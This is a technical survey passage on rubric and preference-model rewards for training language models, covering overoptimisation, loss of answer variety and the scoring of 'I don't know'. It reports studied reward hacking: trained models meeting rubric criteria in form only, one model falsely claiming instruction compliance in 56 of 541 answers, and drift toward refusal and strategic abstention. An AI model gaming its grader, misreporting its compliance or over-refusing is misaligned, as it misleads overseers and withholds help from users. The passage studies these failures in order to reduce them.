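HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses rubrics to evaluate models on 5,000 conversations about health. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation, and a language model checks each response against the criteria for its conversation. The results can be broken down into five areas, such as accuracy and completeness.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics for training in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They collected about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 scientific ones. Language models then wrote a rubric for each question from its reference answer, with 7.5 criteria on average. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150,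 because rapid correction is dangerous. The rubric's two most important criteria are applying the formula and recommending the lower dose. A less important one is explaining why the correction is only partial.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using groups of sixteen answers and GPT-4o mini as the grader. They turned the rubric into a reward in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the grader checks each criterion separately and a program computes the weighted score. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric and rates the answer from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did better overall, with relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond over training on ratings from a grader that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer.

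GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain may come from learning to write answers that this grader scores highly. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because it is a multiple-choice test.

A further experiment used 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on expert answers | 20.4% |
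| Ratings without a rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Ratings with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Ratings with a rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Ratings with a rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Ratings with the clinicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer did about as well as a reference answer alone. Writing the rubric from the reference answer added about four points and did as well as using the clinicians' own criteria.

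The weights mattered little. In a separate comparison, a full rubric gave 37.2%, a rubric without importance labels gave 38.8%, and one with only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. Removing the criteria that describe mistakes to avoid had no effect. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that such criteria are hard to write because the writer has to predict the model's mistakes.

### Item response theory in place of added points

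Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replaced the weighted sum with a method they call Rubric Response Theory. It applies item response theory, the statistical model from educational testing, with the answers as candidates and the criteria as questions:

1. A small network reads the prompt and a criterion, and predicts the criterion's difficulty b and discrimination a.
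2. A grader, GPT-5.5, decides which criteria each of the eight answers in a group meets.
3. A program finds the quality z that best explains an answer's pattern of passes and failures, assuming that quality follows a bell curve around 0. This z is the reward for GRPO.
4. The network learns from the new verdicts, because criteria become easier as the model improves.

The common logistic formula for item response theory wouldn't solve the problem of ties, because it ranks answers by another weighted total, the sum of the discriminations (a) of the criteria they pass. Yazdani and colleagues instead set the probability of a pass to Φ(a(z − b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a criterion's difficulty (b) also affects the ranking.

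Surprising verdicts affect an answer's z more than expected ones. Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a discrimination of 1, and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. An answer that fails only the hardest criterion gets a z of 0.34, while one that fails only the easiest gets 0.25, because a good answer would rarely fail an easy criterion. An answer that passes only the hardest criterion gets −0.25, while one that passes only the easiest gets −0.34.

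On four sets of prompts, Qwen3.5-4B met 71.0% of the criteria before training, 73.4% after GRPO with added points, and 75.1% after GRPO with the new reward. The 1.7-point difference between the two rewards is uncertain because Yazdani and colleagues trained each version only once. With two other models, the difference was −0.2 and 0.1 points.

The saving in computation is more convincing. In 52% to 81% of cases, all answers in a group got the same verdict on a criterion, so that criterion couldn't affect their ranking when points were added up. The new method can predict which criteria will separate the answers and check those first. When it checked only half of the criteria, the trained model still scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full checking, whereas checking a random half lowered ordinary GRPO's score by 2.3 points. Grading was the slowest part of training, so the method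 shortened each training step by about a quarter on the two sets where it was timed.

The theory assumes that all the criteria measure a single underlying quality, so it doesn't suit a rubric that asks for both brevity and detail, where passing one criterion makes it harder to pass the other.

### Checking rubrics against experts

If a language model writes the rubrics, developers need to know whether the criteria are the right ones. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, developed a rubric for rewriting users' questions as search queries. Experts graded only about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Before training, they compared the rubric's scores with held-back expert grades.

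Their reward combined the rubric with a graded measure of the search results. It varied within 44% of GRPO groups, compared with 6.5% for a reward of 1 or 0, so many more groups contributed to training. Search results improved by up to 6% on one measure and 6.7% on another. The experiment doesn't show how much the rubric contributed, because the measure of search results was also finer than a reward of 1 or 0.

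Liu and Wang compared generated rubrics directly with rubrics that experts had written for 542 prompts. Their own system, ReVeR, writes criteria from the prompt alone. It was closer to the experts than systems trained on criteria that separate good answers from bad ones, but still far off:

| Rubric generator | F1 against experts, chat | F1 against experts, instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 22.8 | 32.2 |
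| Rubric-ARM | 23.6 | 34.9 |
| ReVeR | 32.1 | 46.3 |
| ReVeR after reinforcement learning | 27.0 | 38.1 |

In the last row, Liu and Wang rewarded the rubric generator when its rubric gave the better of two answers a higher score. The rubrics became less like the experts', yet on the same prompts they still gave the better answer the higher score about as often as before. The reward had favoured graded criteria such as general accuracy, which rarely produce ties, over strict requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. A rubric can therefore rank answers fairly well without including what the task requires.

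ReVeR also avoids trading strict requirements against style. If an answer meets h strict rules and its average on the graded criteria, each scored from 0 to 100, is g, the reward is

$$S = h + \frac{g}{101}$$

The second part is always below 1. An answer that meets three rules and averages 10 on the graded criteria scores 3.10, while one that meets two rules and averages 100 scores 2.99.

Good criteria still need a grader that can apply them. One prompt required the letter p at least fifteen times, and the two answers contained it sixteen and thirteen times. ReVeR's grader counted the letters with a short program and chose the first answer in all six runs. Rubric-ARM had the same criterion, but its grader only read the answers and chose the second every time. After GRPO training with Rubric-ARM's grader, a model explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions in 56 of 541 answers, up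 from one before training, but it followed them less often than before.

### Rewarding what an answer contains

A reward that only penalises mistakes can teach a model to say little. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) found this in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* when they used a preference model to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model safer. The model drifted towards refusing requests, and its average helpfulness score fell from −2.65 to −12.23. With a method that gave feedback on individual tokens, the score fell only to −4.03.

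*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to counter the same tendency in long factual answers. Two language models wrote lists of required and optional points for each question, and a third merged the lists to reduce omissions. An answer earns up to 0.8 in proportion to how many required points it covers. Once it has covered all of them, optional points can earn it another 0.2. If the crack and the flood are required and the month is optional, naming only the crack earns 0.4, naming both earns 0.8, and "I don't know" earns nothing.

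They trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards. The grounding reward was 1 if the source text or general knowledge supported every sentence, and 0 otherwise. The combined reward weighted grounding at 0.5, coverage at 0.4, and preference over the untrained model's answer at 0.1.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | Wins in creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 46% | 16.0 | 21% |
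| Grounding only | 41% | 33% | 11.7 | 11% |
| Coverage only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 | 38% |
| Combined | 27% | 50% | 24.9 | 29% |

With the grounding reward alone, the model made fewer unsupported claims, partly because it made fewer claims overall. When trained only for coverage, it made three times as many claims, and nine in ten answers contained something unsupported. The combined reward raised all four figures above the untrained model's. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it raised all of them except the number of claims, which fell slightly. But the combined reward lost much of the gain in accuracy, and nearly three quarters of Qwen's answers still contained at least one unsupported sentence.

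### Taste, foresight and adversarial critics

Rubrics work best when the author can say in advance what a good answer needs. A developer who finds that the bridge rubric rewards "I don't know" can add a criterion within minutes. To correct a preference model, the developer usually has to collect new comparisons, and may not notice the fault at all because the model gives a score without an explanation. Bansal and colleagues wrote a rubric from about 100 graded examples, while preference models typically learn from tens of thousands of pairs.

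A preference model works better than a rubric for a poem or a joke, because people can often say which of two they prefer without being able to say why. A criterion such as "is funny" still leaves the grader to decide what is funny. The experiments don't show which method is better overall. Rubric rewards did well in medicine, science and instruction following, where many requirements are easy to state, and much of the benefit in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment came from the reference answers on which the rubrics were based.

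Unforeseen mistakes remain a problem for any fixed list. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, address it by having a second language model, the critic, look for one flaw in each answer. If $v_c$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion c and 0 when it doesn't, an answer that must meet every criterion earns

$$\prod_c v_c = \min_c v_c$$

A single failure is therefore enough to reject the answer, and nobody has to list or check the other criteria. Training works as follows:

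1. The model being trained writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The critic reads each answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it.
3. An outside check, the validator, decides whether the critic is right.
4. If it is, the critic earns 1 and the answer 0. Otherwise, the answer earns 1 and the critic 0.
5. Both models learn from the results, so the critic keeps looking for whatever mistakes the other model still makes.

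The bridge answer gives two true causes and a false one, the lorry. A good critic would pick out the lorry, and the validator would look it up in the council's records.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, with Wikipedia as the validator's source. The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies generated by Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Share correct | Checks during training |
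|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65% | – |
| Preference model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72% | – |
| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 87% | 438,949 |
| Critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 89% | 76,800 |

The critic matched or slightly beat exhaustive checking with less than a fifth of the checks. Its small lead in accuracy came with slightly fewer correct claims, and the test covered only 50 people. The method also works when exhaustive checking is impossible, as in programming tasks, where the critic proposes an input on which the program might fail. Using 9% as much training data, models trained this way scored higher on average than those trained with two earlier methods.

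The approach depends on having a trustworthy validator. We can check a date of birth on Wikipedia or test a program by running it, but neither method can establish whether a critic is right that a poem is dull.

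## What goes wrong when a score is optimised

A score that closely matches people's judgements of ordinary answers can still be a bad target for training. Agreement studies use the answers a model usually writes, whereas optimisation favours the answers that score highest. Some of those high-scoring answers are very good, but the grader simply overrates others.

### Choosing the best of many answers

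In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the answers' true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For 99% of answers, the score equals the quality. The other 1% are poor answers with a quality of −2, but the grader gives them a 5. If people pick the better answer from random pairs, this grader agrees with them 98% of the time.

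| Candidates | Chance of at least one overrated answer | Average score of the chosen answer | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| 13 | 12% | 2.08 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.09 | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | −2.00 |

With four candidates, the grader usually picks a good answer. With 1,000, about ten are overrated, and the grader almost always picks one of them. Quality peaks at 13 candidates and then falls while the score keeps rising, an effect called overoptimisation.

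A large answer space makes such mistakes hard to find in advance. With four labels, a developer can check the score of every possible answer. If a model effectively chooses among a billion texts, a grader that overrates 1% of them overrates ten million. Even if the grader overrates only one answer in 10,000, an agreement study with 500 answers has a 95% chance of including none of the overrated ones, while one pass of GRPO over 5,000 questions, with sixteen answers each, samples about eight. Training then makes similar answers more probable, so later rounds sample more of them. Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this effect because it leaves the model unchanged.

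Random errors in the score are less dangerous. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. If the score is quality X plus independent noise Z, both follow bell curves and both have a mean of 0, then the expected quality of an answer with score s is

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

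If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the score is a real gain in quality. Optimisation is then less effective than it looks, but it never lowers quality. Quality can fall only if the grader makes its worst mistakes on high-scoring answers, as in the example, or on answers unlike those it was tested on.

### Overoptimised preference models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this effect carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a preference model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller models using PPO or best-of-n sampling. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score,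 called the gold score, rose and then fell.

They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting version by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n sampling, it is approximately ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for four candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in the gold score closely followed

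$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here α describes the benefit of optimisation and β how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. Both values differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

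Larger preference models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the preference models were barely better than chance. Enlarging the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters reduced the benefit of optimisation but hardly changed the amount of overoptimisation. These experiments treat the gold score as the truth, so they don't measure any further loss that arises where the gold score differs from what people want.

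Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the data consist of M comparisons. If the KL divergence is at most K, then

$$\text{gain} \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The best of n draws from a bell curve is at most about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean, so even a perfect grader brings slowly diminishing returns. M comparisons also provide information about at most 2M answers, which limits how many a policy can usefully choose from. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the formula, further optimisation can't add to the guaranteed limit and may exploit the grader's errors.

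Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and preference models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They used 600 to 300,000 comparisons and chose among up to 8,192 answers per question. The highest gold score rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where M is the number of comparisons, although ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest model. Growth is slow in both cases, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40%. These experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, so they don't cover some of the problems that can arise in reinforcement learning.

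### Overoptimised judges and rubrics

Overoptimisation also occurs when the grader is a general language model with a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong grader. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met were unanimously rated as unmet by a panel of three stronger models.

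| Subject | Grader in training | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o mini | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o mini | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the grader GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, but by the end most of the new credit it gave was undeserved. The medical model trained with it reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

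A strong grader can't correct a rubric that omits something important. With the rubric, the panel preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model on 86% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and under 9% on mistakes it should avoid. The panel agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as well as human graders agree with each other, but Mahmoud and colleagues didn't check its overall preferences against people's in the same way.

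Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B. They trained it with GPT-4o mini as the grader and tested it on questions from other sources, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger grader. On medical questions, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger grader's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late in training, the model's answers met many of the rubrics' criteria on form but added little content. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a different failure, in which a preference model had learned to reward a superficial feature of answers, and the model being trained exploited this until training collapsed.

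Optimising a score can make a model much less accurate even when part of the reward depends on correctness. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward stayed around 0.50 while exact matches on separate test questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's reward rose during training, but on 320 test questions the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes.

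A crude score doesn't always cause such a decline. Chang and colleagues trained models using BLEU as the score, and the models improved. But the training made only one pass over 5,000 prompts, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen under much stronger optimisation.

### Losing correct answers

Training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers even when the grader makes no mistakes. The expected reward is highest whenever every answer is correct, so a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as high as one that gives many different correct answers.

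Suppose a model asked about the bridge names the crack 30% of the time, the flood 10% of the time and the lorry 60% of the time. The crack and the flood are both true causes and earn a reward of 1, while the lorry earns 0. The average reward is 0.4, so the softmax slopes are 0.18 for the crack, 0.06 for the flood and −0.24 for the lorry. The crack's score therefore rises three times as fast as the flood's. If training follows the exact slopes in small steps until only 1% of answers are wrong, the model names the crack 95% of the time and the flood 4%, down from 10%, even though the flood earned full reward throughout.

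Sampling can speed up this loss because GRPO can't reinforce an answer that isn't in the sampled group. If each sample has a 10% probability of being the flood, the flood is missing from 19% of groups of sixteen, and this rises to 85% when the probability is 1%.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses slightly different assumptions and proves, in a simplified setting, that training raises each correct answer's probability in proportion to its starting value. The crack would then still be three times as common as the flood, but the difference between them in percentage points would grow.

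Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of variety at each stage of training in the Olmo 3 models. On school mathematics problems, the reinforcement learning stage of one version removed 37% of the base model's variety. Supervised training had also reduced variety, so the reward isn't the only cause. The loss harms a user who wants every cause of the bridge's closure, though not one who needs only a single cause.

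Common measures of success can hide the loss. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves one problem with probability p, its chance of success within k attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Pass@k depends only on how often the model is right. A model that always gives the same correct solution has the same pass@k as one that alternates between ten different correct ones. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, 2026) found that a GRPO-trained model's correct solutions were 15% less varied in wording than a comparison model's, after allowing for length. Varied wording doesn't imply varied methods, a distinction that *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) examines in mathematical reasoning.

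Pass@k can still show that a model has lost the ability to solve some problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that a base model solved 28.5% of OlympiadBench problems on the first attempt and 78.5% within 256 attempts. GRPO raised the first figure but lowered the second. One new method avoided this trade-off on OlympiadBench, so training by reward doesn't always cause it.

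### Scoring "I don't know"

A model can decline to answer in free text, but a fixed list of labels usually doesn't allow this. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being correct earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so a guess never scores lower. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

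They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question. If the model should answer only when its confidence is above t, a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The original preprint has 2, a misprint that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.) An answer with a 90% chance of being correct then earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average, one with a 75% chance earns 0, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

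If the model that can correctly answer 80 of 100 birthday questions guesses on the other 20, it gets about 0.05 more right on average. Guessing therefore raises its expected score from 80 to 80.05 under ordinary scoring, but lowers it to about 20 with the 3-point penalty for each wrong answer. The traditional penalty of 1/(K − 1) for a question with K options corresponds to a threshold of only 1/K.

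*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule in which a correct answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t, so the expected score is p − t. These scores are the original rule's scores multiplied by 1 − t, so both rules have the same effect within a GRPO group. This version also keeps the penalty below 1, whereas the original rule gives a penalty of 99 at a threshold of 0.99.

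The scheme works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. If it is 90% confident in answers that are correct 60% of the time, it will keep answering and lose points. A model may also report low confidence and answer anyway. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models continued to give wrong answers when the penalty far outweighed the possible reward. Training on the penalty could change this, but GRPO can reinforce "I don't know" only if the model sometimes produces that answer.

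It is also unclear whether one model can follow every threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that stating the threshold makes this possible in principle, because the model can answer whenever its confidence is high enough. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that failed when training included thresholds from the full range. The researchers blamed the noise that the varied thresholds added to the reward.

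Penalties also magnify the grader's errors. Suppose a matcher rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. An answer with an 80% chance of being correct has only a 72% chance of passing. With t = 0.75, the model scores better by saying "I don't know" unless its real confidence is above 83%. A grader that accepts wrong answers makes bluffing more attractive.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the best penalty for an error would depend on the harm it causes, which varies with the user and the application. The rule also treats all errors alike, and a single wrong date in a long biography would make the whole answer count as an error. It ignores other ways to express uncertainty, such as giving a season instead of a date or asking a question.

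Punishing mistakes can also make a model say too little. Wang and colleagues saw this in Qwen3-4B, and the effect was stronger in their DeepSeek model. When they rewarded only grounding, the DeepSeek model's share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 51%, but its average number of claims fell from 19.4 to 8.6 and its coverage fell from 36% to 16%. *Better Call Reward* describes its legal model's failure as strategic abstention, so a model can also over-optimise for the credit it gets for declining to answer.

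### Limiting how far the model moves

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is one remedy. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and τ the strength of the penalty, the objective is the expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the solution:

$$\pi^*(R) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(R)\, e^{\,r(R)/\tau}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every answer that the starting model could give keeps some probability, and two answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions. The penalty can therefore protect the flood answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty only opposes the pressure towards a single answer, so developers have to choose its strength carefully.

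The penalty also doesn't distinguish good answers from overrated ones. In the example where the grader gives 1% of answers a 5, the solution raises their share to 10% when τ is 2, 48% when τ is 1 and 97% when τ is 0.5, whether or not those answers deserve a 5. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and didn't improve that score at a given distance from the starting model. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

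### Better, more numerous and newer graders

As with panels of judges, combining several graders helps only if their errors differ. If two graders each overrate 1% of answers independently, either one alone will almost certainly overrate at least one of 1,000 candidate answers. If the developer uses the lower of the two scores, the chance of an overrated answer among the 1,000 falls to about 10%.

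The evidence for this remedy is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups of preference models reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), combining preference models from different families gave worse answers than using no extra safeguard, and so did penalising length. Random checks with a more reliable score worked better, particularly when the checks were frequent and the penalties mild. Rare checks with severe penalties barely helped, even though the expected penalty was the same. Using a better grader may be safer than adding more graders, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that wrong credits did not increase with GPT-OSS-120B.

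Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes, and retrain the preference model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new preference model for each, the gold score rises by

$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

The second stage adds 0.69βd, while the tenth adds only 0.11βd. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same throughout, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining slowed overoptimisation in practice, but that each round helped less than the one before.

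When answers are scored with a rubric, a simpler option is to vary the criteria. Yang and colleagues ignored a random part of the rubric at each training step, using the same remaining criteria for every answer in a group. Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger grader's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on scientific ones, but it hardly changed the highest score reached during training. The ordinary runs peaked at 31.2% and 67.5%, so stopping them there would have worked better than continuing to train with this method. However, a developer needs a reliable second grader to find the peak.

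### Checking with people

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to choose when to stop training without a second grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main training runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training grader's score kept rising almost to the end. This method can't detect flaws in the rubric, because it measures only how closely the model follows it.

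*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends evaluating the final model with human judgements that were not used in training. Evaluating it with another language model may not be enough, because in Li and colleagues' experiment with PrefBERT, GPT-4 rated the long answers far more highly than people did.

A fairly small human check can be enough if the developer only needs to detect a large decline. With 200 blind comparisons between an early and a late version of the model, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, which is small enough to detect a 60% preference for the early version. The questions should be new, and some should be of a different kind from those used in training. If the developer uses the same human ratings to choose among many versions, the winner's rating will be somewhat too high, so the final estimate should use new ratings.
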